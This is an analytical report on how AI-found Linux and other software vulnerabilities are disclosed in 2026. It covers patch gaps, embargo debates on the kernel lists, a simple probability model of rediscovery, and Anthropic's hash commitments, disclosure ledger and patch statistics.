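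Anthropic published its report on 17 August, 128 days after the date it gives for the patch. Its usual wait is 45 days, which would have ended on 26 May. Publishing then would have made a root exploit public six weeks before Red Hat's main fixes, so the longer wait protected some users. By August, however, two other exploits were already public, so the delay no longer gave users much protection.

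The wait also limited what outsiders could know. They could see from April that a flaw had existed and from July that someone could exploit it, but Carlini's report, which explains the flaw and how his exploit used it, stayed private until August. If Red Hat had known about the March exploit in May, it might have rated the flaw higher and fixed it sooner.

### The patch gaps compared

| Flaw and affected users | Fix in public source | Update available | Patch gap | Exploit public |
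|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, kernels 6.18 and 6.19 | 1 April | 11 April | 10 days | 29 April |
| Copy Fail, older long-term kernels | 1 April | 30 April | 29 days | 29 April |
| Dirty Frag (ESP flaw), stable kernels | 5 May | 8 May | 3 days | 7 May |
| Epoll flaw, Debian trixie | 2 April | 30 April | 28 days | By 8 July |
| Epoll flaw, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | 2 April | 8 July | 97 days | By 8 July |

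The start date for Dirty Frag is the date on the commit. The gap is only one day if counted from 7 May, when the fix entered the networking tree.

Dirty Frag had the shortest gap, but it put users in more immediate danger than Debian users faced from the epoll flaw, because the exploit appeared before the update. Red Hat's gap was 97 days, but by luck its main fixes arrived at about the same time as the first known public exploit. The original fix had been public since 2 April, so someone could have secretly built an exploit from it at any point after that.

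### Attacks seen after disclosure

Attackers have exploited Copy Fail. On 1 May, two days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited (The Hacker News, 2026). CISA gave federal agencies until 15 May to fix it (CyberInsider). UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) mentions attacks as early as 30 April, but only at second hand.

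CyberScoop reported that researchers had not yet established how many organisations the attacks had affected. It also reported hundreds of further exploits within five days of publication, most of them apparently AI-written copies that changed the colours or the programming language. That count largely reflects how easy the script was to copy, and is very weak evidence of how many machines attackers broke into.

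The timing suggests that attackers started with Theori's exploit rather than the fix, which had been public for four weeks. This evidence is weak because Copy Fail leaves the file on disk unchanged, so an earlier attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

The evidence for attacks with Dirty Frag is much weaker. On 8 May Microsoft described "limited in-the-wild activity" that could have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. The two attacks can look alike because both can tamper with the cached copy of the same system program. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, which runs to July, lists Dirty Frag as having public exploit code but no active exploitation.

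Red Hat's ticket for the epoll flaw records a public exploit but no attacks. The Wisconsin tracker marks Bad Epoll, the second race in the same code, as actively exploited, but it cites no incident, and Chung's published exploit is not evidence of one.

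## Whether AI-found bugs can be kept secret

Theori reported Copy Fail 37 days before publishing it, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it in that time. The embargo on Dirty Frag failed after four hours. An embargo protects users only if nobody else works out the flaw before the update arrives, and many developers now doubt that anyone can count on this for bugs that AI can find.

### The argument from rediscovery

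A bug collision happens when two or more parties independently discover the same flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that many disclosure norms, including its own, were based on the assumptions that collisions were unlikely and that fixes moved at human speed. It now rejects both assumptions. It says collisions are increasing as models improve, but gives no figure.

Finding a serious kernel bug used to take rare skill, and the few people who had it could work for months without reading the same code. Now anyone can give one of a handful of models the same public source code and much the same prompt. The security group for CPAN, an archive of Perl libraries, argues in MetaCPAN's *revised disclosure delay* that a bug one person has found with these tools can be found by anyone else using them.

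A model that can find a bug won't necessarily find it soon. In Heelan's test, o3 found the known flaw in only 8 of 100 runs, so two people using the same model may well find different bugs. But if many people are searching, a low success rate is enough for one of them to find a given bug.

On 28 April, before Copy Fail became public, Jeremy Stanley told the oss-security list he was "sorely tempted" to treat every bug found with a language model as trivial for others to discover, and to stop embargoing such bugs. Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the maintainers of the kernel and of three DNS servers seemed to agree. But that same week, the maintainers of two of those servers, BIND and Unbound, still gave Linux distributions more than a day's private notice of new fixes, according to Openwall, which publishes the dates of every embargo on the linux-distros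 list.

### The kernel's rule

On 3 May 2026 Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's private security reports, proposed new documentation on which bugs count as security bugs. Automated tools were producing a flood of security reports, most describing ordinary bugs. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, replied on 6 May that the text should go further and say that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public".

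Torvalds argued that a bug someone can find with "more or less standard AI tools" is by definition not secret. In his view, secrecy is the only reason to have a private list, and it makes bugs harder to fix. He conceded that the disastrous state of his inbox might have influenced him.

Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, answered that this was "only 99.9% true". He had learned from finding bugs with these tools himself that how a person works with the tool matters a lot and luck matters even more. A reporter who had done much of the thinking might have found a bug that nobody else had. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases but did not know how to phrase it, because most reporters believe they have done something exceptional. Copy Fail would have been a good candidate for the exception, since Taeyang Lee had told the AI tool which route an attack could take.

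The best evidence for the rule also comes from Tarreau, who said the number of duplicate reports had "exploded" over the previous few weeks, with up to three reports of the same issue within two days.

Kroah-Hartman wrote on 8 May that he would "violently agree" with Torvalds, and he too pointed to the duplicates. He also claimed that all modern language models feed their output back into later versions, which makes the findings "totally public", and that outside companies at the very least monitor the output. This second argument is weak. Training and releasing a new model takes months, so such feedback can't explain why several people report the same bug within two days.

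Kroah-Hartman did want to keep full reproducers, the programs or steps that trigger a bug, out of public view. Tarreau then suggested handling reports differently depending on whether the finder had used AI. Those who had not would write privately to the maintainers and the security list, with every reproducer they could share. Those who had would write to the maintainers and the public lists, never the security list, and would hold back the reproducer. He called AI-written reproducers a "gray zone", because the finder would have to send them to the maintainers in a second message. He also did not want maintainers who had never received a security report to face an intimidating AI-written one alone.

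The rule that followed in the Linux kernel documentation is stricter than Tarreau first wanted. Anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have valid reasons to think it is not. The stated reason is that several researchers find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day". The finder should mention that a reproducer exists but not post it, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

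The private list remains open for urgent bugs. To qualify, a bug must give attackers an ability they should not have on a correctly configured production system, and must be so easy to exploit that it is an imminent threat to many users. Anyone unsure whether a bug qualifies should report it privately.

It is unclear whether an urgent bug that AI found, such as another Copy Fail, should be treated as public. The sentence about AI makes no exception for urgency, but a later passage only lists the use of AI as one possible good reason to consider a bug public. If the bug is treated as public, kernel developers would release the fix immediately, without the usual option of a 7-day delay. The distributions would also get no private warning, because Openwall tells people to post public bugs to oss-security instead of linux-distros.

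The rule is also broader than Torvalds's argument for it. He was writing about standard tools, but the documentation covers any AI assistance, including models that only a few people can use. OpenAI's run of an unreleased model on the kernel is mixed evidence on whether this difference matters. A third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, so even an exclusive model finds many bugs that other people find. But some of the other two-thirds may be bugs that no public model would find for a long time.

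The rule is the same in copies of the Linux kernel documentation from June and September 2026. By September, however, developers had added instructions for AI assistants, and one seems to contradict the rule. It tells the assistant to address the patch to the maintainers and the public list, but the report and the reproducer to the maintainers only. Elsewhere, the same document says the report will go to a public list.

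If finders follow the new instruction, outsiders will see a fix without an explanation of why it matters. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a similar, older Linux practice in which developers fix a bug publicly but tell only a closed list of engineers about its security impact.

### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose n other people are searching the same code, and each has a chance r of finding a particular bug on any given day. One searcher misses it on one day with probability 1 − r. All n searchers miss it for t days with probability (1 − r)^(nt), which is very close to exp(−nrt) when r is small.

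The table uses n = 20 searchers and r = 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance per searcher per day. These values are illustrative, not measurements. The last column assumes that 2 of the 20 searchers are attackers and counts only them.

| Days of secrecy | Chance that nobody else finds the bug | Chance that no attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87% | 99% |
| 14 | 76% | 97% |
| 30 | 55% | 94% |
| 60 | 30% | 89% |
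| 90 | 17% | 84% |

On these numbers, a week of secrecy is fairly safe, but three months usually fails. The two right-hand columns make a 90-day embargo look very different, though, and the last column is closer to what users care about. An honest second finder normally reports the bug too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a 2026 case in which Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one, reported both, and then helped the maintainers respond.

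An honest finder can still end an embargo by publishing, as Dirty Frag showed. The true risk therefore lies somewhere between the two columns.

The formula also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half are easy (r = 0.0019) and half are hard (r = 0.0001), which leaves the average at 0.001. Over 90 days, 43% of all the bugs would stay unfound, rather than 17%, because searchers would miss most of the hard ones. But a bug that someone has just reported is probably an easy one. If the finder was a typical searcher, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is, and the chance that nobody else finds it within 90 days falls to 7%. The best argument for treating AI-found bugs differently is that finding a bug through an ordinary search with a common model is evidence that another search will find it too.

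By the same reasoning, a bug that took unusual skill to find is safer to keep secret. This supports the exception that Tarreau wanted.

Searchers also do not work independently or at a steady pace. The chance of a second finder within one day is only 2% with the assumed values, but the kernel's developers say this happens often. Either the real rates are much higher for the bugs they receive, or searches come in bursts. Bursts are likely, because a new model or a famous bug sends many people to the same code at once. Copy Fail sent people to the code where Dirty Frag was found, and a second researcher reported one of Dirty Frag's two flaws nine hours after the first researcher did. Even a one-week embargo is risky during a burst, though a longer one may keep a bug secret in a quiet period.

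A measured collision rate would be more useful than any of these assumptions. If one bug in ten drew a second report within 30 days, a constant rate would leave about 73% without a second report after 90 days (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Tarreau's figure of three reports in two days is a maximum, not an average. A third of OpenAI's flaws were already public, which shows a large overlap but not how quickly it arose. Anthropic could calculate a rate from its records, since it knows when it reported each bug and may learn from the maintainers who else reported it. Even that rate would leave out attackers, who do not report what they find.

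### The case for private reports

Peisach (2026) objected in the same kernel thread that a bug anyone could find may still be one hardly anyone knows about. The code has always been open, and AI only makes the flaw easier to notice for people who ask it to look. A public report alerts everyone else, including attackers, before there is a patch.

A public report saves attackers from having to search for the bug. It names the affected file and often the function, since the kernel's documentation asks for both. Withholding the reproducer makes an attacker do more work, but AI models can now build exploits from published fixes, and a clear description of the bug may be nearly as useful to them as a fix. Torvalds is right that some attackers may already know about the bug, but publishing the report reveals it to the rest.

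The rule is easiest to defend when a fix arrives with the report. Kroah-Hartman expects this because the same tools can write fixes. The documentation tells finders to have their tool propose a fix and to test it. For a minor bug with a working patch, private discussion gains little. But users of older kernels waited 29 days for the Copy Fail fix after it entered the main source, and a public report in March would have made them wait even longer with the flaw exposed.

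Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs. That seems optimistic for Linux, where developers add new code constantly. The futex flaw that Carlini reported in March, for example, was only ten months old.

Maintainers also have limited time. GNOME (2026), which develops a desktop for Linux, called the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel pressure to fix a published bug urgently. It instead cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported from 1 August. According to *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026), most GNOME maintainers who fix a bug during its embargo do so within the first 30 days. After that, secrecy mainly kept away outside contributors, who sometimes attempt a fix once a flaw has a CVE. GNOME thought 30 days would probably have suited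 it better even without AI. Coopersmith's message also quotes another developer, Sebastian Pipping, who hoped other projects would not copy the change.

The number of reports makes any deadline harder to meet. Silvanovich reports that Google's Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it once found a few a year. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. If finders published every flaw after 30 days, a large share would have no fix.

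When Project Zero consulted software makers on shorter deadlines, they feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that engineers might put bugs reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones reported by others, or stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten its deadline in stages. Silvanovich still expects the benefit of waiting to shrink, because attackers are increasingly likely to find a flaw while it is under embargo.

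### What each policy gives outsiders

The main policies differ most in whether they set a date when outsiders can expect evidence. The table shows these policies as of early December 2026.

| Who | When a flaw becomes public | What outsiders see before that | What they get then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, AI-found bugs | At once | Nothing | The report and the discussion of a fix, but no reproducer |
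| linux-distros | Within 14 days of the first message | Sometimes an unexplained fix | Enough detail to fix the flaw; exploits up to 30 days later |
| Project Zero | On day 90 | The vendor, product and report date | The technical details, whether or not a patch exists |
| Anthropic | After a patch or 90 days | Running totals | Full details, normally 45 days after a patch |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | Nothing guaranteed | Varies, usually with the maintainer's consent |

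Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the Google policy that outsiders can most easily check. Soon after each report, Project Zero lists the vendor, the product and the date, so anyone can see 90 days later whether the details have been published. Users have until then to update, so a patch released on day 47 gives them 43 days and one released on day 90 gives them none. Project Zero has made five exceptions in twelve years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

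Under the model's assumed values, shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 would raise the chance that nobody else finds a bug during that time from 17% to 55%. Anthropic will make this cut for serious bugs a year before Project Zero does.

Silvanovich argues that deadlines shouldn't depend on severity, because severity affects how much harm a bug can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. This argument is only partly convincing, because attackers look hardest for serious bugs, and a maintainer who can fix only some bugs in 30 days should fix the serious ones first.

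Anthropic keeps more discretion than Project Zero. It can grant short extensions, and it can agree on a longer schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. From 2027, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, down from 30. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic's overdue reports from 2026 will be the first real test of its policy, because it has promised to publish them once their extension runs out.

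OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives outsiders the least assurance that a flaw will be published. OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only if the maintainer agrees. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maintainer is unreachable or has not acted with proper care. A flaw could therefore stay private indefinitely without OpenAI breaking its policy, and outsiders could not tell whether the fix was slow or the claim was mistaken.

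OpenAI's policy also partly conflicts with the kernel's rule. OpenAI keeps first reports private and avoids public bug trackers by default, but it also promises to respect each project's procedures, and the Linux kernel's procedure for AI-found bugs is to report them to a public list.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes how more people would be told about a flaw at each stage. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Selected distributors and security firms then get time to prepare, followed by governments and, once the fix and plans have settled, a wider group of distributors and operators. The last stage is publication and help with installing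 the patch.

This could protect many more users than a sudden announcement, but each additional recipient could leak the flaw. The participants would reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, or a public patch revealed it. OpenAI has not decided how long the secrecy should last and has asked maintainers and researchers for their views.

The linux-distros list has the shortest fixed limit, and its record is the most useful for judging how embargoes work in practice. Openwall lists when each private message was sent and when the public post followed. From January to October 2026 the list received 139 reports of bugs that were still private, and half the embargoes lasted less than 6.73 days. Monthly reports rose from 3 in January to 22 in October, so the kernel's rule has not ended the use of embargoes elsewhere. In May two embargoes on Linux flaws ended within hours, one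 on Dirty Frag and the other on a logic bug in the kernel's check on whether one program may inspect another. The logic bug should have stayed private for more than five days but became public after three and a half hours.

Some embargoes overran the 14-day limit. The longest, at almost 58 days, covered a supposed chain of flaws in the software that starts a Linux machine. The finder had asked for 90 days, and the report was labelled "AI slop" in the subject line when it reached the public list.

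## Hash commitments: evidence for bugs that are still secret

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, but it named only three. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, looked up the three and found that none seemed to have a CVE. Malcolm wondered whether the others lacked one too, but had no list to check. In April Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of an even larger number of vulnerabilities, because more than 99% of what Mythos Preview had found was unpatched. For some of them they published hash commitments instead.

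### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. To make a commitment, a researcher writes a report, calculates its hash and publishes only the hash. After the bug is fixed, the researcher publishes the report, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the earlier hash.

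A hash commitment works only if nobody can recover the report from the hash and the researcher can't later produce a different report with the same hash.

Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224, a version of the SHA-3 standard that produces 224-bit hashes. To cheat, they would have needed two documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or more than 100 trillion years at a trillion documents a second. The researchers credit both properties to SHA-3's "pre-image resistance", the difficulty of finding a document that fits a given hash. But fixing the content depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any two documents that share a hash, because the person making the commitment can choose both documents in advance. SHA-3 has both kinds of resistance, so this doesn't weaken their commitments.

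A hash can fail to hide a document that is easy to guess. Suppose a researcher published the hash of only the sentence "Firefox has a use-after-free in its XSLT code". An attacker could replace "XSLT" with the name of each part of Firefox and hash the results until one matched. Researchers usually prevent this by adding random text to the document before hashing it. A full report or a working exploit is too long and specific to guess.

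### What Anthropic sealed in April

Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes, seven of which concern browsers or Linux. Two are for browser exploit chains. Four cover two Linux privilege escalation findings, each with one hash for the report and another for the exploit. The last is for a report on a KASLR bypass.

Even if Anthropic opened all seven commitments, they would support only part of what it said in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had exploited flaws in every major browser. The two browser exploits among the seven are unlikely to cover Chrome, Firefox and Safari, since each has its own engine. Carlini and colleagues also mentioned nearly a dozen Linux exploit chains, but published hashes for only two.

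They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document behind it, but on 17 July 2026 their post still showed all fifteen bare hashes. None of the documents behind the seven appears to have been published since, so there is nothing yet to check those hashes against.

### When the documents were due

Anthropic's deadline for opening a hash is 90 plus 45 days after it reports the flaw to the maintainer, not after the post of 7 April. The hash for a flaw reported on 23 March was due to be opened by 5 August, and the hash for one reported on 1 June by 14 October. The hashes still unopened in July therefore don't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because only those for flaws reported by 4 March would have been due by then.

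Any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 23 July was overdue by 5 December. Anthropic hasn't said when it reported the sealed flaws, but most of the seven are probably overdue. It would be odd to announce a working browser exploit in April and then wait more than three months to tell the browser's maker.

There may be innocent reasons for the delay. A browser chain can use flaws in several programs, each with its own maintainer and disclosure deadline, and Anthropic can't safely publish the chain until the last flaw is fixed. In November Anthropic also gave the maintainers of some late flaws another 30 days. When it announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected partners, Anthropic promised the specifics only after a fix was in place, so under that wording an unpatched flaw could stay secret forever. Anthropic could clear this up by posting a report date next to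 each hash, which would tell attackers very little.

Some of the sealed flaws may already be public under another name. The futex and epoll flaws fit the description of the two sealed Linux findings, since Anthropic reported both in March with working exploits. Anthropic published its reports on both flaws on 17 August. If these are the sealed findings, their documents were due on 5 and 11 August. A reader could hash the published emails with SHA-3-224, but a single different line break would change the result, so a mismatch would not show that the flaws are different.

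The sealed flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language may also match a public bug. The GCVE vulnerability database credits Anthropic with finding an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust-based virtual machine monitor. A malicious guest could use it to crash the monitor and possibly run code on the host. The bug is very close to the April description, but only the sealed document could confirm that they are the same flaw.

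### The disclosure ledger

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic published a ledger of hashes for its findings in open-source software. The ledger is much larger than the April list and uses a different format. Each entry has a 128-character SHA-3-512 hash of a record with labelled fields. Opening a ledger entry therefore doesn't open an April hash, even if both concern the same bug.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in the sealed record. The record identifies the finding by an identifier, project, title, bug type and location in the code, and gives the times when the finding was discovered and the record was created. It also includes severity ratings from Claude and an outside firm, a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the bug. The last field is a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic leaves a field empty if it didn't know the value when it calculated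 the hash, or chose not to commit to it.

Outsiders see more of an entry as it moves through disclosure:

| Stage | What the ledger adds |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | The status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | The identifier, project and type of bug, with a link to the sealed record and usually an analysis |

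Anthropic labels an entry "disclosed" once it has told the maintainer, which does not mean the bug is public. At that stage an outsider can see that Claude rated some flaw high, but not whether it is in the Linux kernel or a video player. Project Zero does name the vendor and product at this stage.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. It marks an entry as a duplicate if the bug is the same as another of its own findings. It marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if the issue was already known, or if somebody edits the record, since any edit changes the hash and requires a new entry. An entry withdrawn before it was opened shows only its hash and commitment date, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a false alarm or a corrected typo.

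After an entry has been opened, Anthropic keeps its identifier and gives the date of any withdrawal and the reason, if it recorded one. It normally leaves the report up too. But it can cancel the opening, and then it takes down both the report and the sealed record, so it is safer for anyone who may want to repeat a check to save a copy.

### Checking the epoll entry

The epoll flaw, CVE-2026-43074, is one of the Linux findings that Anthropic has opened. A reader can check it as follows:

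1. Find the entry ANT-2026-CM0TCREP and download its sealed record, a file called `preimage.json`.
2. Calculate the file's SHA-3-512 hash, for example with OpenSSL or Python. (SHA-512 is an older function and gives a different answer.)
3. Compare all 128 characters with the hash on the page, which begins `23e00ddc` and ends `4499ade`.
4. Compare that hash with a copy of the ledger that somebody outside Anthropic saved before 17 August, when Anthropic opened the entry.

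The reader has to hash the downloaded file, because the page displays the record with added spaces and line breaks. Hashing text copied from the page would give a different result.

The fourth step matters most because Anthropic supplies both the record and the hash on the page, so it could have made both on 17 August and they would still match. A copy of the hash from before that date would rule this out. Alan Coopersmith told the oss-security mailing list about the ledger the day after it opened, but his message describes the ledger without reproducing the hashes, so it is independent evidence of the ledger's existence but not of its contents.

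### Commitment dates that are older than the hash

The page for the epoll flaw is labelled "Committed 2026-03-29", but the creation time inside the sealed record is 14 May. The hash covers the whole record, including that time, so nobody could have calculated it in March. The true date is at least 46 days after the one shown, and well after the kernel's developers had published their fix.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux*, the entry for the futex flaw, has the same problem. Anthropic created its sealed record nine seconds before the epoll one, probably as part of a batch. The commitment date shown is 24 March, which matches the discovery time in the record to the minute. But Claude must have discovered the flaw earlier, because Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers the day before. The recorded time is more likely to be when somebody logged the flaw.

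| Flaw | Report sent | Patch released | Sealed record created | Commitment date shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ksmbd (ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV) | 16 February | 4 March | 29 March | 8 May |
| Futex | 23 March | 11 April | 14 May | 24 March |
| Epoll | 29 March | 11 April | 14 May | 29 March |

For each of the three flaws, Anthropic created the record after the patch, so these hashes never served their purpose of providing evidence of a bug while it was still secret. They could have provided such evidence only for the unpublished exploit details.

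Anthropic now acknowledges that the commitment date comes from its own records and "can be earlier than the date the hash was computed". At launch, it said the ledger allowed a finding's "existence and commitment date" to be proved without revealing its content. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* also described publishing each hash immediately after an outside firm had validated the finding, but no outside firm has rated the futex or epoll flaw. The newer wording is accurate, but it means the dates can't prove most of what they were supposed to. The reliable date is the day an outsider first saved the hash, which can't be earlier than 22 May for any ledger entry.

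The April hashes are better in this respect. Journalists and researchers read the post when it came out, so independent copies from April should be easy to find.

### An almost empty record

Carlini and colleagues warned in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that their sealed files "could be empty". At most one file could literally be empty, because all empty files have the same hash and the fifteen hashes are all different. But the files could still contain notes, a failed exploit or nonsense.

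Something close to this has happened in the ledger. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes a flaw in ksmbd, one of the kernel's file servers. A client could send a size so large that the kernel read it as a negative number, which passed a check meant to limit the size. The client's next message then overflowed a buffer. The page labels this analysis "sealed at approval", but the sealed record contains none of it. The record's description, location and technical details are empty, and its title is "nsfd one", which looks like a misspelling of nfsd, the kernel's other file server.

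If this record matches its hash, that proves only that Anthropic had noted a high-severity Linux finding under that title. Anthropic could have attached the analysis of almost any Linux bug to it afterwards, though there is no reason to think it did. The kernel's public history is much better evidence than the hash, because it contains a 23 February fix for the ksmbd flaw, written by the Anthropic researcher who reported it.

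The epoll and futex records are far more useful because they contain Anthropic's full sealed emails to the maintainers, which describe the exploits in detail. But the proof-of-concept field is empty in both, so nothing ties the records to the exploit files themselves. If Anthropic later published an exploit for either flaw, a reader couldn't use the ledger to check that it was the one from March. In April, Carlini and colleagues did hash several exploits directly.

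### What a match does not prove

A match between a document and an early copy of its hash proves that the document existed when the copy was made and has not changed since. This is useful evidence when the document is detailed, because someone who can correctly describe a flaw before it is public has either found it or learned of it from someone who did.

A hash commitment doesn't prove that the bug was new. Somebody else may have reported it earlier, or the maintainers may already have been working on a fix. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noticed several entries whose patch was dated before Anthropic's report to the maintainer, which could mean that someone else found those bugs first.

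A matching hash also doesn't prove that the bug was serious. The severity rating in the record is an opinion, and hashing it doesn't make it correct. Nor does hashing verify any statement about how the bug was found. A match for the futex record would show that Nicholas Carlini described the model's role before the email became public, which makes it less likely that he changed his description later, but it would still be his own account.

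The ledger also has no field for the model's name, the prompt, the number of runs or the help people gave, all of which a reader would need to judge the model. The page for the ksmbd flaw credits Mythos Preview, but this credit is outside the sealed record. It is also doubtful, because Anthropic dates the discovery to 14 February, and an early version of the model became available for internal use on 24 February, according to the model's system card. Either the team had access before then, or the date or the credit is wrong.

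Failed attempts are missing too. Someone who seals a hundred guesses and opens only the five that turn out to be right will look very skilled. A complete list of what was sealed guards against this, because outsiders can count what stays closed. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes helps, as does its promise to release at least the fifteen documents from April. The labels on the April hashes also help, because everyone would see if a file listed as a browser exploit chain contained something else when it was opened.

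But a count of closed entries is hard to interpret. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the large majority were closed for a good reason, since they were still waiting for a patch or a deadline. An outsider can't tell those from entries that Anthropic would rather not open. This will become easier as the deadlines pass, provided that Anthropic gives a reason for every entry it withdraws.

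### Other ways to prove a secret finding

Readers can't learn anything about a bug from its hash until someone publishes the text that was hashed. During the embargo, they have to rely on a person who has seen the details.

The six security firms that Anthropic pays to reproduce its findings do part of this. They can catch false alarms, which a hash can't. But Anthropic chooses the firms, and it publishes their results as totals instead of letting each firm vouch for particular findings. It also sends many findings to maintainers without this check, including the futex and epoll exploits, two of its most impressive Linux results.

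Maintainers are better witnesses because they know the code, can tell whether a report is new to them, and have little reason to flatter the finder. Mozilla's confirmation of the 271 Firefox bugs was convincing for these reasons, and Mozilla published it before making any of the reports public. Google and Apple could give similar totals for the browser flaws that Anthropic says it reported. The kernel's security team could not easily do so, because it keeps reports confidential. Maintainers can usually confirm only the flaw, because few have time to test an exploit.

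The best evidence for an exploit is a demonstration to a trusted third party. The third party could install the current version of a browser with all its defences on and put a secret in a file that no web page should be able to read. If the finder's page retrieves the secret, the exploit works. This test would settle the doubts about which defences were on when Anthropic tested its own exploits, because the third party would choose the settings. Google's kernelCTF programme checks Linux exploits in a similar way, by having researchers break into machines that Google runs.

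The finder has to trust the tester, though, because whoever controls the machine can record the attack. If the finder supplied the machine, the finder could rig it. A demonstration also doesn't show how much of the exploit was the model's work. To judge that, the tester would need the records of the model's runs, including the failed ones. Anthropic has shared such records before, with Lee and Brumley for ExploitBench.

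A hash would be much more useful alongside a demonstration. The tester could hash the exploit file before running it, then publish the hash with a short statement of what the exploit did, on which version and with which defences enabled. Readers would have a witness's account during the embargo and could check the file afterwards. Anthropic could have done this for its two browser chains in April without revealing either flaw. Eight months later, outsiders still have only the company's claim that the chains work.

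## What the totals show: reports, patches and severity ratings

Anthropic also publishes running totals that include the bugs it is keeping secret. They cover thousands of findings, so they are a better guide than individual reports to how often the models are right and how often a finding leads to a fix. The dashboard of 2 November 2026 seems to be the latest, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted its figures on 30 November.

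### From candidate to patch

Anthropic counts its findings at each stage, from a possible bug flagged by the model to a released fix. The May column comes from the dashboard's first version.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | November share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
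| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12% of those reported |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, counted before anyone checks it. Nobody knows how many of the 37,966 candidates are real.

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came from the 6,009 findings that outside firms judged valid. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. More than 4,000 of the valid findings are therefore missing from the reported total. Some are duplicates, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms don't have enough people to report them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)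 described human checking as the bottleneck.

Reports roughly tripled between May and November, while patches grew more than sixfold, so the share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November. This drop could mean maintainers are falling behind, or only that many reports were new.

The low number of patches made some people suspicious. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had given three reasons for the low number: most of the reports were recent, Anthropic was probably missing fixes that maintainers shipped without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

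The first reason is weaker now. By 2 November, every report sent by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, about 60% of them would still have no known patch. (The real share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since found that some of its reports were duplicates.)

Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only patched bugs, and Anthropic knew of patches for only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. The average therefore probably leaves out the slowest cases and understates the true figure.

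Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, describes a much smaller AI search that has had a larger share of its findings fixed. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so that average doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic sent some projects reports in bulk, which its average doesn't show. Cornelißen, who runs the smaller search, credits its higher fix rate to checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it.

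### Which software the totals cover

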